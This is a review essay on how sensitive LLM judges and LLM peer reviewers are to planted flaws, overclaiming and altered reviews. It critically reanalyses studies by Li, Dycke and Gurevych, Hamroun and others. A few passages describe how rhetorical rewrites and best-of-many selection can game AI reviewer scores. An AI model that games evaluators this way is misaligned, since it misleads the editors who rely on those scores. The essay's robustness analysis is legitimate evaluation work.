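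Dev and colleagues provide the only direct comparison of older and newer models on the same edits, and it shows no clear progress. GPT-4o, from 2024, caught three more of the 16 damaged agent records than Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, but that difference could easily be due to chance. On essays written to deserve particular scores, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.96 with the intended ones, compared with 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o may have had an advantage there, because GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family, wrote the essays.

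None of the six studies tested the strongest models of 2026, which may well be much more sensitive. Doddapaneni and colleagues published their altered answers, so a tester could have a current model judge them and compare the result with the 2024 figures. A higher score would be encouraging, but the model might have seen those answers during training, so the tester should also make new edits of the same 22 kinds.

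## What do the edits to papers, reviews and rebuttals show?

Judges of short answers missed a lot of deliberate damage. An LLM reviewer has to find the damage in a whole paper, and a meta-reviewer also has to weigh it against what other people wrote. Li and colleagues tested both roles in a February 2025 preprint, using 508 papers accepted at ICLR 2024. GPT-4o wrote most of the edits and was the main judge, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was the second judge.

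The study has four main conclusions. LLM reviewers often blame missing methods on bad presentation. Meta-reviewers let a "strong reject" from the reviewers override everything else. Meta-reviewers also give too little weight to rude or incomplete rebuttals, and can mistake hostile or false reviews for thorough ones. The study's tables support the conclusion about strong rejections, at least for GPT-4o. The other three conclusions have much weaker support.

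### A reviewer that hardly reacted

As a reviewer, GPT-4o read only the paper. It scored contribution, soundness and presentation from 1 to 4 and the whole paper from 1 to 10. These are the average changes after each edit, where −0.00 is a fall that rounds to zero:

| Edit to the paper | Contribution | Soundness | Presentation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated novelty | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
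| Missing methods | −0.02 | −0.00 | −0.00 | −0.07 |
| Typos and clumsy wording | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.00 | −0.04 |

The average paper received about 54 presentation edits, but its presentation score hardly changed. Removing methodological details also barely changed the soundness score. The scores Gemini gave changed just as little. Its dimension scores changed by less than 0.02 on average and its overall scores rose by 0.04 to 0.06, but none of these changes was significant.

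Two judges from different companies gave the same result, which is fairly good evidence that they barely penalised this kind of damage, but weaker evidence that they couldn't recognise it. An accepted ICLR paper is long, and a reader may still find enough detail to trust the rest when eleven passages are vague. In the published example of a soundness edit, GPT-4o replaced the sizes of three models with a remark that the appendices discuss the specifics. A reviewer who believed it would have little reason to lower the score.

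### Are missing methods mistaken for bad writing?

Only one of the twelve changes in the table was statistically significant: the presentation score fell after GPT-4o removed methods. Li and colleagues call this their most significant finding about the reviewer and conclude that the reviewer fundamentally misunderstands the quality dimensions.

A change that rounds to zero is weak evidence for that conclusion. The researchers also ran twelve tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one significant result is not surprising. Gemini's presentation score didn't fall significantly after the same kind of edit.

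Even a large fall in the presentation score might have been correct. The study defines good presentation partly by whether readers can tell what the authors did and why. If the hospital paper says only "we tested the program on patient records", readers no longer know what the authors did. The editing prompt for soundness even told GPT-4o to add ambiguous descriptions. A judge would therefore have been right to lower both scores, and the problem would be that the soundness score stayed the same.

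The researchers' printed example, a theoretical paper about how neural networks converge during training, doesn't support their argument. After the soundness edit, contribution and soundness each fell from 4 to 3, presentation fell from 3 to 2, and the overall score fell from 8 to 6. So the judge did not single out presentation. It attributed the lower presentation score to the dense mathematics, and it had made much the same complaint about the unaltered paper. Neither review mentions a missing method.

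Judges do confuse qualities with each other, but the better evidence for this comes from a study earlier than the peer review one. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) made 18 kinds of edit to 1,000 short texts, such as summaries of news stories and conversations. Each edit was meant to damage one quality and any broader quality that includes it. A spelling mistake, for instance, makes a text less grammatical and therefore less fluent, but it doesn't make the order of the ideas less logical.

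Forty annotators checked these expectations on a sample. When they had detailed definitions of the criteria, their judgments matched the researchers' expectations in 94.4% of cases. GPT-3.5 then scored the texts on eleven criteria, from 1 to 5:

| Edit | Should lower | Average fall | Should not lower | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Grammaticality | 3.65 | Coherence | 1.16 |
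| Facts that contradict the source | Non-contradiction | 3.68 | Grammaticality | 2.78 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | Coherence | 0.15 | Grammaticality | 0.17 |
| A deleted sentence | Informativeness | 0.11 | Simplicity | 0.01 |

In one example, a man in the original summary is told that other brands are better than Apple. In the edited version, he is told that Apple is the best brand and that he should avoid Samsung at all costs. The edited sentence is grammatical, but edits of this kind lower a text's grammar score by 2.78 points on average, a spillover too large to mistake for noise.

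Hu and colleagues tried to stop the model from lowering scores that an edit should not affect. They told it to use only the stated criterion, had it list the relevant faults before scoring, and had it check its evaluation afterwards. None of this helped much. The model behaved similarly when they gave it no criterion, which suggests that it applies a general standard of quality whatever it is asked to score. GPT-4, a stronger judge that they tested on a fifth of the texts, was better at lowering the right scores but worse at leaving the others alone.

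So the misattribution that Li and colleagues describe is plausible, but their own reviewer reacted too weakly to show it. Both studies did find a weak response to missing information. GPT-3.5 took off only 0.11 points for informativeness when a summary lost a whole sentence, and GPT-4o gave the same soundness score when a paper lost its methods. The summaries were short, and GPT-3.5 could compare them with the source text, so the length of a scientific paper can't be the only reason judges overlook omissions.

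### One unchanged score, two interpretations

After GPT-4o filled the papers with typos, none of the reviewer's scores changed significantly. Li and colleagues treat the unchanged presentation score as a lack of sensitivity, since it should have fallen. They treat the unchanged contribution and soundness scores as appropriate robustness, since typos don't affect either.

Each interpretation is reasonable on its own. But the judge hardly lowered its contribution and soundness scores when those qualities did get worse, so it looks more like a program that always prints 7 than a robust judge.

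The equivalence tests add almost nothing to the evidence of robustness because the researchers used wide margins, 0.5 for the dimension scores and 1.0 for the overall score.

A change on a scale from 1 to 4 lies between −3 and +3, so the standard deviation of the changes can't be much more than 3. With 508 papers, the standard error is then at most 3/√508, or about 0.133. If an ordinary paired test finds no significant difference, the average change is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. The 90% interval used in the equivalence test extends another 1.645 standard errors, so the furthest it can reach is

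(1.96 + 1.645) × 0.133 ≈ 0.48

This is inside the margin of 0.5, so any dimension score that passes the test for "no significant difference" also passes the equivalence test, though the Wilcoxon test the researchers used can differ slightly from an ordinary paired test. The overall score could fail only if the changes had a standard deviation above 6, which is implausible on a scale from 1 to 10.

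A margin of 1.0 is also too wide for the overall score. The reviewer's prompt lists six possible ratings: 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. A 6 is just above the acceptance threshold, and a 5 is just below it. If every paper fell from 6 to 5, the conference would reject all of them, yet the average change would be only one point.

The researchers ran the equivalence test, with a margin of 1.0, only where the Wilcoxon test had found no difference. Running it everywhere would have contradicted their other results. They report that damaged papers, reviews and rebuttals raised the scores GPT-4o gave as a meta-reviewer, but the largest of these average increases was 0.48, so all of them would have counted as no meaningful change. That margin is hard to defend, because an average increase of 0.48 isn't necessarily trivial. It could mean that about a quarter of the papers rose from 6 to 8.

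### Strong rejections do sway the meta-reviewer

As a meta-reviewer, each model gave a paper an overall score and either rejected it or accepted it as a poster, a short "spotlight" talk or a full oral presentation, the highest honour. Li and colleagues used three prompts. The *score-only* prompt requires the score and the decision without reasons. The *dimension* prompt first requires scores for contribution, soundness and presentation. The *template* prompt requires a report of about 500 words, explaining why the score is not higher and why it is not lower.

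Changing the reviewers' ratings to "strong reject" had by far the largest effect on GPT-4o. The table shows how the share of rejected papers changed, in percentage points:

| Judge | Prompt | Ratings changed to "strong reject" | The other eight edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Dimension | +45.9 | −7.9 to −4.7 |
| GPT-4o | Score-only | +45.5 | −1.4 to 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | Template | +32.8 | −3.0 to −0.8 |
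| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Dimension | −10.1 | −15.1 to −7.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Score-only | +19.0 | −3.7 to −1.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Template | +3.5 | −1.6 to +1.2 |

For GPT-4o, no other edit changed the rejection rate by more than eight points. Noise or a badly measured baseline might explain a change of a few points, but not one of 33 to 46 points. The effect also appears under all three prompts.

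Under the dimension prompt, rejections rose by 46 points while the average overall score fell by only 0.01. That small drop doesn't fit, because a model that rejects almost half of the papers it previously accepted should also score them lower. The contribution score did fall, by 0.84 points, so the researchers may have confused two columns or extracted the wrong number from some replies. The decisions are probably more reliable than the scores.

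Gemini's results are much less consistent. With the score-only prompt, it also rejected far more papers. With the dimension prompt, it rejected fewer papers than before the edit, and the change was about the same as for the other edits. The reviewers' ratings therefore seem to have had no effect on Gemini's decisions with this prompt, even though it was the prompt that made GPT-4o most responsive to them.

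GPT-4o may not have made a mistake, since the edit made each paper's reviewers unanimous. The stronger reason for concern is that the written comments remained favourable. In the printed example, Collie, a paper about testing whether language models can follow constraints, drops from 8 to 5 and from acceptance to rejection. Yet the two reports praise and criticise it in similar terms, and both mention doubts about its novelty and about constraints that seem arbitrary. GPT-4o apparently took the verdict from the ratings and fitted the same criticisms to it.

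A tester could find out how far this goes by changing one reviewer's rating at a time. A meta-reviewer that followed a single unexplained "strong reject" over three favourable reviews would be much harder to excuse.

### Why did damaged papers score higher?

Almost all the other edits raised the overall score GPT-4o gave as a meta-reviewer, including those that made the material worse. The table shows the average changes for both judges.

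| Edit | GPT-4o, dimension | GPT-4o, score-only | GPT-4o, template | Gemini, dimension | Gemini, score-only | Gemini, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper: exaggerated novelty | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Paper: missing methods | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Paper: typos | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Reviews: false criticisms | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
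| Reviews: hostile tone | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.15 |
| Rebuttal: hostile tone | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.17 |
| Rebuttal: incomplete | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.08 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| Rebuttal: typos | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.11 | 0.04 | −0.15 |
| Reviews: "strong reject" | −0.01 | −1.65 | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.45 | −0.14 |

With the template prompt, the three edits to papers raised GPT-4o's score by 0.47, 0.48 and 0.47. Li and colleagues explain these increases separately, but the edits do very different kinds of damage, and it would be a strange coincidence if each independently raised the score by almost the same amount.

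The researchers suggest that the meta-reviewer believed the exaggerated claims, and their example is consistent with this. After the exaggeration, the score of a paper about ToRA, a mathematical reasoning system, rises from 6 to 8, and the recommendation changes from a poster to an oral presentation. The first meta-review questions the novelty of the paper's techniques, while the second calls such criticism valid but limited.

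But papers with typos and no added claims gained about as much. GPT-4o made both edits to the same papers, so the typos can serve as a rough control. Compared with them, overclaiming adds 0.02 points with two of the prompts and nothing with the third. The typos are not a neutral edit, and the real effect of overclaiming could be larger if the judge penalised them. In that case, the reward for GPT-4o's rewriting minus the penalty for typos would have to happen to roughly match the gain from the overclaiming edit under every prompt.

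The reviewer's results are a stronger objection. When GPT-4o read the same exaggerated papers without the reviews and rebuttals, its average score fell by 0.04. If the exaggerated claims had caused the increase of almost half a point, they should have raised this score somewhat too.

The researchers suggest that the meta-reviewer noticed the typos but misread the rebuttals as promising to correct them. This could explain why it didn't lower the papers' scores, but not why a paper with corrected typos should score higher than one that never had any.

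The example given can't support the claim anyway, because the two reports it compares are about different papers. The report from before the edit is about Collie, and the one from after it is about the theory of neural networks. The later report mentions that the authors had corrected typos, but the rebuttal was written for reviewers who had read the original paper, so it probably refers to mistakes that were already there.

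The researchers' general explanation for the increases is **self-preference**, since GPT-4o was judging text that it had partly written. Comparison with Gemini partly tests this explanation. Gemini had written none of the text, yet it raised its scores for the altered papers by 0.20 to 0.53, and by more than GPT-4o did with two of the three prompts.

A judge might also favor text by any language model. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated peer review with several models as reviewers, and all of them gave higher average scores to papers written by language models than to papers written by people. That would explain why Gemini favored GPT-4o's rewrites, but not why neither model gave significantly higher scores to the same papers when it read them without the reviews.

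Self-preference fits the rebuttal results better. GPT-4o gave higher scores when it had damaged the rebuttal itself, while Gemini gave lower scores with two of the prompts. One would expect this if GPT-4o favoured its own writing and Gemini detected the damage. But the differences are small, and a problem with either model's baseline could also produce them.

**A shared artifact.** False criticisms of the paper raised scores almost as much as the edits to the paper itself. The paper was unchanged in this case, so exaggerated claims or smoother prose in the paper can't explain the increase. The same four edits had similar effects on Gemini. With the dimension prompt, for example, they raised its score by 0.40 to 0.46, while the other rewrites of reviews and rebuttals lowered it by 0.05 to 0.11. Gemini's rejections fell by 14 to 15 points after each of the four edits and by 7 to 10 after the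 others.

The content of these four edits doesn't obviously set them apart. The researchers may have processed or scored them differently from the rest. Perhaps the models scored them in one batch on another day, or the software assembled their text differently.

The baseline may also be unreliable. With the score-only prompt, all nine edits reduced the share of papers that Gemini accepted as spotlights by 17 to 22 points. The edits include typos in a rebuttal, insults in a review and a strong rejection from every reviewer. All nine comparisons should share the same baseline run on the unaltered papers. If Gemini accepted unusually many papers as spotlights in that run, every edit would seem to reduce the share by about 20 points.

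The printed examples hint at similar variation between runs for GPT-4o. The unaltered Collie paper appears in two of them, both with the template prompt, and gets a 6 in one and an 8 in the other. One paper isn't enough to estimate the noise floor, but a two-point difference between runs is four times the average increase that the researchers are trying to explain, and as large as the rise in the ToRA example.

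Ordinary noise in single scores would mostly cancel out over 508 papers, so it can't produce an average gain of 0.47 points. A systematic difference between the baseline run and the later runs could. Rescoring the unaltered papers alongside the edited ones would have revealed such a difference. Including neutral rewrites by GPT-4o would also have tested for a general effect of rewriting. If those had gained 0.47 points too, the gains wouldn't have needed a separate explanation for each kind of damage.

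Some edited papers may also have been matched with the wrong originals. For edits to papers and rebuttals, the researchers report a kappa of 0.02 to 0.23 between GPT-4o's decisions before and after the edit, and 0.08 to 0.24 for Gemini's. Decisions on the same paper thus agreed little more than they would by chance. Lopsided or noisy decisions can lower kappa, but so can mismatched papers, as in the Collie example. Mismatches wouldn't change the averages, but they would change the results of the Wilcoxon tests. Gemini's percentages also correspond to whole numbers of papers only if the total was 517, not 508, so the two judges may not have evaluated exactly the same set.

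A shared artifact seems the most likely explanation for most of the increase, although the published numbers can't prove it. Overclaiming and self-preference may also have contributed.

### Would people have done better?

Li and colleagues think that meta-reviewers may mistake hostile or false reviews for thorough ones. This explanation is odd because the paper's score rose when a review contained three extra criticisms. If those criticisms made the review seem more thorough, the meta-reviewer should have taken them more seriously and lowered the score.

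People do mistake padding for thoroughness when they evaluate the review itself. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) report a randomised experiment at NeurIPS 2022, another machine-learning conference. They lengthened ten reviews of ten papers without adding information, by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract, and writing out the reviewer's numerical ratings in words. The average length rose from 268 to 755 words.

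The 458 evaluators were reviewers and meta-reviewers from the conference who hadn't handled these papers. Each saw one review, either the original or the long version, and didn't know that the experiment was about length. They scored the review's overall quality from 1 to 7 and rated their agreement with four statements about it from −2 to 2.

| Score | Average gain from useless length |
|---|---|
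| Overall quality (1 to 7) | 0.56 |
| Covers all the required aspects | 0.83 |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 |
| Supports its evaluations | 0.31 |
| Understands the paper | 0.25 |

All of these gains were statistically significant, although the gain for understanding was only barely so (*p* = 0.04). Copying an abstract neither shows that a reviewer has understood the paper nor supports any of the reviewer's judgments. Human evaluators therefore let one impression affect other scores, as GPT-3.5 did with contradictory summaries. The largest gain was for coverage, where a hurried reader could most easily mistake a long answer for a complete one.

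Experience with meta-reviewing didn't prevent the effect. The 124 meta-reviewers scored the long versions 0.39 points higher, compared with 0.58 for the 334 reviewers, but there were too few meta-reviewers to show that they were less susceptible. The experiment also used only ten reviews, so it is better evidence about these evaluators than about reviews in general.

Goldberg and colleagues randomly assigned people to versions because someone who reads both will recognise the second. An LLM judge can read both in separate sessions, so testers can compare its two scores for the same paper. But studies of LLM judges often have no human comparison. Li and colleagues, for example, didn't give the altered papers, reviews or rebuttals to human meta-reviewers, so their results can show that GPT-4o differs from an ideal judge, but not that it does worse than the people it might replace.

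### Have newer models changed the picture?

Nobody appears to have repeated the nine edits with 2026 models. The closest experiments are in *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a journal article that tested two LLM referees on papers submitted to ICLR 2025. The researchers changed how prestigious the authors' institutions seemed, how strongly the paper stated its claims, and whether a rebuttal confidently disputed a criticism without evidence. They report that the referees favoured famous institutions, penalised cautious writing and gave in to the confident rebuttals.

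These results make it more plausible that LLM reviewers can reward overclaiming, even though the earlier study doesn't show it. They also suggest that a better edit for rebuttals would be to add an unsupported claim that the reviewer is wrong. Such a claim gives a judge a reason, though a bad one, to raise the paper's score. An insulting or incomplete reply gives it no reason, so an increase after that kind of edit is hard to explain.

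*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), a preprint from August, varies the rhetoric of whole papers while keeping the methods, settings and reported results the same. It also cites other studies in which repeated paraphrasing, rewriting and overclaiming raised AI review scores substantially. In such experiments, an author keeps whichever version scores best, which is a realistic threat if authors can consult the judge before submitting. But choosing the best of many versions also favours lucky scores, so the gain is a less reliable measure of how much one exaggerated claim raises the score.

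*Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, a September 2026 preprint, reports that most LLM reviewers lowered their ratings on average after edits. Papers that a reviewer had originally scored above its own average usually lost points, while those below it often gained some. The average changes of −0.04 to −0.07 in the earlier study could hide the same pattern, although all of its papers had been accepted, so probably few had very low scores.

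The researchers had switched off the randomness in the reviewers' output, and they conclude that the scores are sensitive to changes in content. That is right, but the fall in high scores and rise in low ones need not mean that a judge treats good and bad papers differently. Suppose a judge always gives the same text the same score, but the score depends partly on accidents of wording. The high-scoring papers will include many whose wording happened to suit the judge. Almost any rewrite will remove some of that luck and lower their average, and it will raise the average of the low-scoring papers for the same reason. Neutral rewrites would show how much of the pattern this explains.

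### What can be kept from the 2025 study

As reviewers, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed their average scores when accepted papers were edited to remove methodological details, add false claims of novelty or introduce many typos. This result is solid for these two models and these edits. As a meta-reviewer, GPT-4o rejected many more papers when all the reviewers' ratings were changed to strong rejections. That result is also solid, but Gemini clearly did the same with only one of three prompts. Following unanimous reviewers also isn't always a fault in a meta-reviewer.

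Damaged papers, hostile reviews and poor rebuttals received higher scores, but the increase may be due to how the researchers measured the scores. This evidence therefore doesn't show that the flaws themselves raised the scores. It also doesn't show that missing methods count as bad presentation.

Settling much of this would take little extra work. The researchers had already scored the 508 papers with each prompt. Another run of the unaltered papers and one set of neutral rewrites would bring their ten conditions, including the baseline, to twelve. Running all twelve in random order on a current model would also show whether the results have changed since 2025.

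## Do LLM reviewers notice a planted flaw?

Li and colleagues analysed only scores and decisions, so the written reviews could have included criticism of the missing methods without affecting their results. A tester who also analyses the written review can check whether it became more critical after the edit or names the flaw.

Dycke and Gurevych took the first approach. They sampled 156 accepted papers from six recent AI conferences, used 18 to develop their prompts and dropped five that had no empirical findings. They turned the remaining 133 papers into 391 versions, each with one broken link in the reasoning, and 540 versions with neutral edits.

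### Twelve reviewing systems, no significant effect

Nine of the twelve systems tested were general language models given a reviewing prompt, which was either generic or included the conference's guidelines. These nine used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, two DeepSeek models and Phi-4. In a tenth system, TreeReviewer, several copies of a model examine different aspects of the paper and discuss them. The other two, Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, are smaller models trained on peer reviews.

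For every altered paper, Dycke and Gurevych compared the new review with the system's review of the original on three outcomes:

- the number of comments about the research logic, which should rise after a damaging edit;
- the share of the review's assertions that are positive, which should fall;
- the overall score, which should also fall.

They then tested whether these changes differed between damaging and neutral edits. Their statistical model accounts for several versions coming from the same paper, and they corrected for testing many systems.

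No system showed a significant difference on any outcome. Before the correction, two of the 36 *p*-values were below 0.05, which is about as many as chance would produce.

The researchers also built an artificial reviewer, the *oracle*, to check that their method could detect a reaction to a planted flaw. The oracle paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper, and for damaged papers it added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. The method easily detected the oracle's reaction on all three outcomes.

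### What the null result rules out

Dycke and Gurevych show the effects as box plots, without confidence intervals or a power calculation. They do report one standardised measure for each system:

*z* = |average change after damaging edits − average change after neutral edits| / standard deviation after neutral edits

They average *z* over the three outcomes. The oracle gets 1.702, while the real systems range from 0.018 to 0.126.

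A rough calculation gives the precision of these numbers. If the changes vary equally after both kinds of edit, and each edit counts as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(1/391 + 1/540) ≈ 0.066 standard deviations

A 95% interval therefore extends about 0.13 standard deviations in each direction. The smallest *p*-value, 0.011, corresponds to an effect of about 0.17, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.30. So the study rules out effects much above 0.3, but not effects of 0.1 or 0.2.

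The ranking of the systems contains almost no information. Because *z* ignores the direction of the difference, a system that didn't react to the flaws would still average about 0.05 by chance, and the median of the twelve systems is 0.052. There's little reason, then, to look for an explanation of why Reviewer2 came first despite being built on Llama 2, a small model from 2023.

A reviewer could have caught some of the flaws without producing a significant result. Suppose the number of comments on research logic has a standard deviation of 2 after neutral edits. A reviewer that added one comment about the planted flaw in a quarter of the damaged papers would raise the average by 0.25 comments, or 0.125 standard deviations. The study would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting this increase, even before the correction for multiple tests. The result is therefore good evidence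 that these systems didn't catch most of the flaws, but much weaker evidence that they caught none.

The oracle doesn't settle this, because it caught every flaw and its reviews barely varied. Its reviews of a paper's original and neutral versions shared 96% of their assertions. The overlap was 27% to 57% for the real systems Dycke and Gurevych measured, even though most of them ran at temperature zero and the edits changed nothing of substance. An oracle that caught a quarter of the flaws and varied as much as a real reviewer would have been a more useful positive control.

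Edits that failed to damage soundness explain little of the null result. Three annotators checked 92 of the altered papers and judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged soundness. If the rest did no harm, the average effect would shrink by only about a tenth. However, the annotators knew where the edits were, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether an edit damaged soundness. Some edits may also never have reached the LLM reviewer, because the researchers removed appendices and cut the ends off papers that were too long for a model.

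*ProReviewer* reused 115 of these papers and measured how often reviews named the planted error. The share ranged from 2% for CycleReviewer, another model trained on reviews, to 27% for the study's own system. DeepReviewer, which both studies tested, named the error in 5% of its reviews. These low rates are compatible with the null result, but there is no count of how often reviews of the undamaged papers made the same complaints, so some of the complaints counted may be ones the reviewer would have made anyway.

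Dycke and Gurevych note that an earlier study found that GPT-4o-mini caught around 40% of errors. They attribute the difference to the kind of error, since spotting a wrong textbook formula takes knowledge but little reasoning. That may be right, but the studies also measured different things. A reviewer could name 40% of the errors without the average tone of its reviews changing much.

### One flaw in each of 200 published articles

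In an October preprint, *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) tested four current LLMs on 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models reviewed each article as published and again with one planted methodological or statistical flaw, chosen to suit the field. The least successful model detected 17.0% of the flaws, and the most successful detected 60.5%.

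The models were also harsh on the articles without a planted flaw, recommending major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews (75.6%). Three of the four models nearly always did so, and one seldom did. The harshest did so for all 200 articles and the most lenient for only 35, which leaves 370 of 400 reviews for the other two, an average of 92.5%.

Hamroun concludes that the models have low specificity, because they object to articles that had passed editorial review, and low sensitivity, because they miss planted flaws. The conclusion about sensitivity is more secure, since some of these articles may have deserved more revision than they got before *Nature* published them. But a model that recommends major revision for every article doesn't help an editor choose between them, even if its individual criticisms are fair.

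### Why a detection rate needs a false-alarm rate

A reviewer could reach a detection rate of 100% by reporting every possible flaw in every paper. To rule this out, the tester also needs the *false-alarm rate*, which is how often the reviewer reports a flaw in papers that don't have it. The detection and false-alarm rates correspond to Chen and colleagues' *R* and 1 − *S*, except that they count named flaws instead of changed verdicts.

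Suppose that 100 of 1,000 submissions train and test their program on the same patients, and that an LLM reviewer detects this flaw in 60 of them. If it also flags 20% of the 900 papers without the flaw, it produces 180 false alarms, and only a quarter of its warnings are correct. A second reviewer with the same 60% detection rate but a 2% false-alarm rate produces 18 false alarms, and 77% of its warnings are correct. An editor could act on the second reviewer's warnings but would soon learn to ignore the first's.

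The overall recommendation is too broad for this purpose. Hamroun's harshest model may have recommended major revision or rejection for 200 different reasons, none of them the flaw that was later planted. A more specific control is to count how often each model's reviews of the original articles already allege the flaw that the tester will add. If a model criticizes small samples in half of all articles, it will seem to detect half of the planted small samples without reading closely.

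That count still misses other kinds of false accusations, which authors also have to answer. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) therefore evaluates reviews for two failures, leaving out serious problems and making serious allegations that should have been dropped or narrowed. It argues that the hard part for AI reviewers is now deciding which criticisms survive a check against the paper, rather than producing them.

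### Omissions, figures and grades of detection

Several other benchmarks from 2026 plant errors in papers, and their detection rates differ widely. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to frontier models and two commercial reviewing tools. The worst system caught 30 errors, the best caught 71, and all the systems combined caught 93.

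The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This fits the weak reactions to missing methods in Li and colleagues' study. Unlike a wrong number, a missing procedure isn't in the text, so a reviewer has to know what a paper should contain to notice it.

Litvak sees combining systems as a good way to catch more errors, because different systems miss different ones. But combining systems also combines their false positives, which the benchmark didn't measure. If five systems each make four false accusations and no two are the same, the author has to answer twenty. Without a count of false positives, we can't tell whether the extra detections are worth it.

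Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors graded from subtle to blatant and found much larger differences between systems. In the category of general issues in machine-learning papers, Skepthical, a dedicated reviewing system, and GPT-5.5 with a structured prompt each detected 84.4% of the errors. These two systems, the best tested, and a structured version of Claude Code also caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. Two open models trained specifically to review machine-learning papers caught 1.7% and 2.8% of all errors in that field. Training a small model to write like a reviewer evidently doesn't teach it to find mistakes, which may also explain the null result for Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer.

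Detection rates also depend on what counts as a detection. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) examined 1,445 reviews of 31 manuscripts in which a figure or similar element conflicts with the text. About 61% of the reviews got as far as the first stage, which is roughly that they discussed the flawed element, but only 3.25% correctly diagnosed the conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of the 47 correct diagnoses. The other five models mentioned the flawed element in 55.4% of their reviews and diagnosed the conflict in under 1%. (These figures count reviews that met a rubric, and people didn't confirm each one.)

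The same reviews could therefore have been given a detection rate of about 60% under generous scoring or 3% under strict scoring. Discussing a figure is poor evidence that a reviewer found its flaw, since reviewers discuss many figures that are fine. The researchers controlled for this by pairing each flawed element with the nearest unflawed element of the same kind. If reviews criticise both equally often, the criticism has nothing to do with the flaw.

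*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used planted errors that are probably easier to find than those of Dycke and Gurevych. The researchers changed a value or a conclusion in one place and deliberately left statements elsewhere that contradicted the change, while Dycke and Gurevych revised the other passages to match.

*Tampered ML* (2026) has one of the better checks that a planted flaw is real. People compare the original experimental design with the altered one, without knowing which is which, and choose the sounder. They are then told what the flaw was and judge whether it was fair and consequential. If they can't identify the altered design as the weaker one, a model that misses the flaw has done no worse than they did.

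### A flaw can be named without costing a point

Suppose the LLM reviewer writes that the hospital paper doesn't explain how its authors validated the program, and still gives the paper a 7. The written comment is evidence that the model found the gap, but an editor who sorts submissions by score would miss it.

One possible reason an LLM reviewer mentions the planted flaw without lowering its score is that the flaw is one complaint among many. LLM reviewers tend to find something to criticise in every paper, so the original may have received just as many complaints, with a trivial one, such as a missing citation, in place of the flaw. If the score depends on the general impression and the number of complaints, it will stay the same. The scale can also be too coarse, or the score may already be as low as the model ever goes. A model that recommends major revision for every article can only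 lower its recommendation by rejecting the paper.

In other cases, as in Doddapaneni and colleagues' tests, the model detects the flaw but does not lower the score. Rewording a paper can also raise its AI review scores, even when the science is unchanged.

An LLM reviewer that names most flaws but rarely lowers its score may help a human editor who reads the reviews, but it may be useless for automatic screening based on scores.

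### How many planted errors do people find?

A detection rate of 60% can be high by the standard of human reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

The larger experiments come from medicine. In a study published in 2008, Schroter and colleagues planted methodological errors in three papers about clinical trials and gave the papers to 607 reviewers. The reviewers found about 27% of the errors, according to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report on an October 2026 preprint by Ruslan Rust and colleagues. Rust and colleagues gave the same papers to 15 LLMs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors, and the weakest found more than half.

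Rust and colleagues also used 58 trials published in 2026, partly because models might have memorised the well-known 2008 papers. Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in the 2026 trials, so memorisation is unlikely to explain its success. According to a Russian news report (Гоменюк, 2026, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*), two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed answer key. Both graders come from Anthropic, as does Opus 5.5, the best-performing reviewer. A fixed key leaves less room for favouritism than an open judgment of quality, but graders from another company would have been better.

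| Reviewers | Material | Planted or known errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 607 people (2008) | Three papers on clinical trials | About 27% |
| 15 LLMs (Rust and colleagues) | The same papers and 58 newer trials | 53–99% |
| Four LLMs (Hamroun) | 200 articles from leading journals | 17.0–60.5% |
| Models and commercial tools (Litvak) | Ten psychology papers | 30–71% |
| Seven systems (*ProReviewer*) | 115 papers with faulty reasoning | 2–27% |

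The comparison between people and LLMs on the 2008 papers is somewhat unfair because nobody had told the human reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found a good enough reason to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes this point in Geekweek's report and notes that an LLM won't stop looking. One fatal flaw is often enough for an editor to reject a paper, so a reviewer who finds 27% of the errors may still reach the right decision. The human figure is also a poor benchmark for the other rows of the table, which cover different papers and errors.

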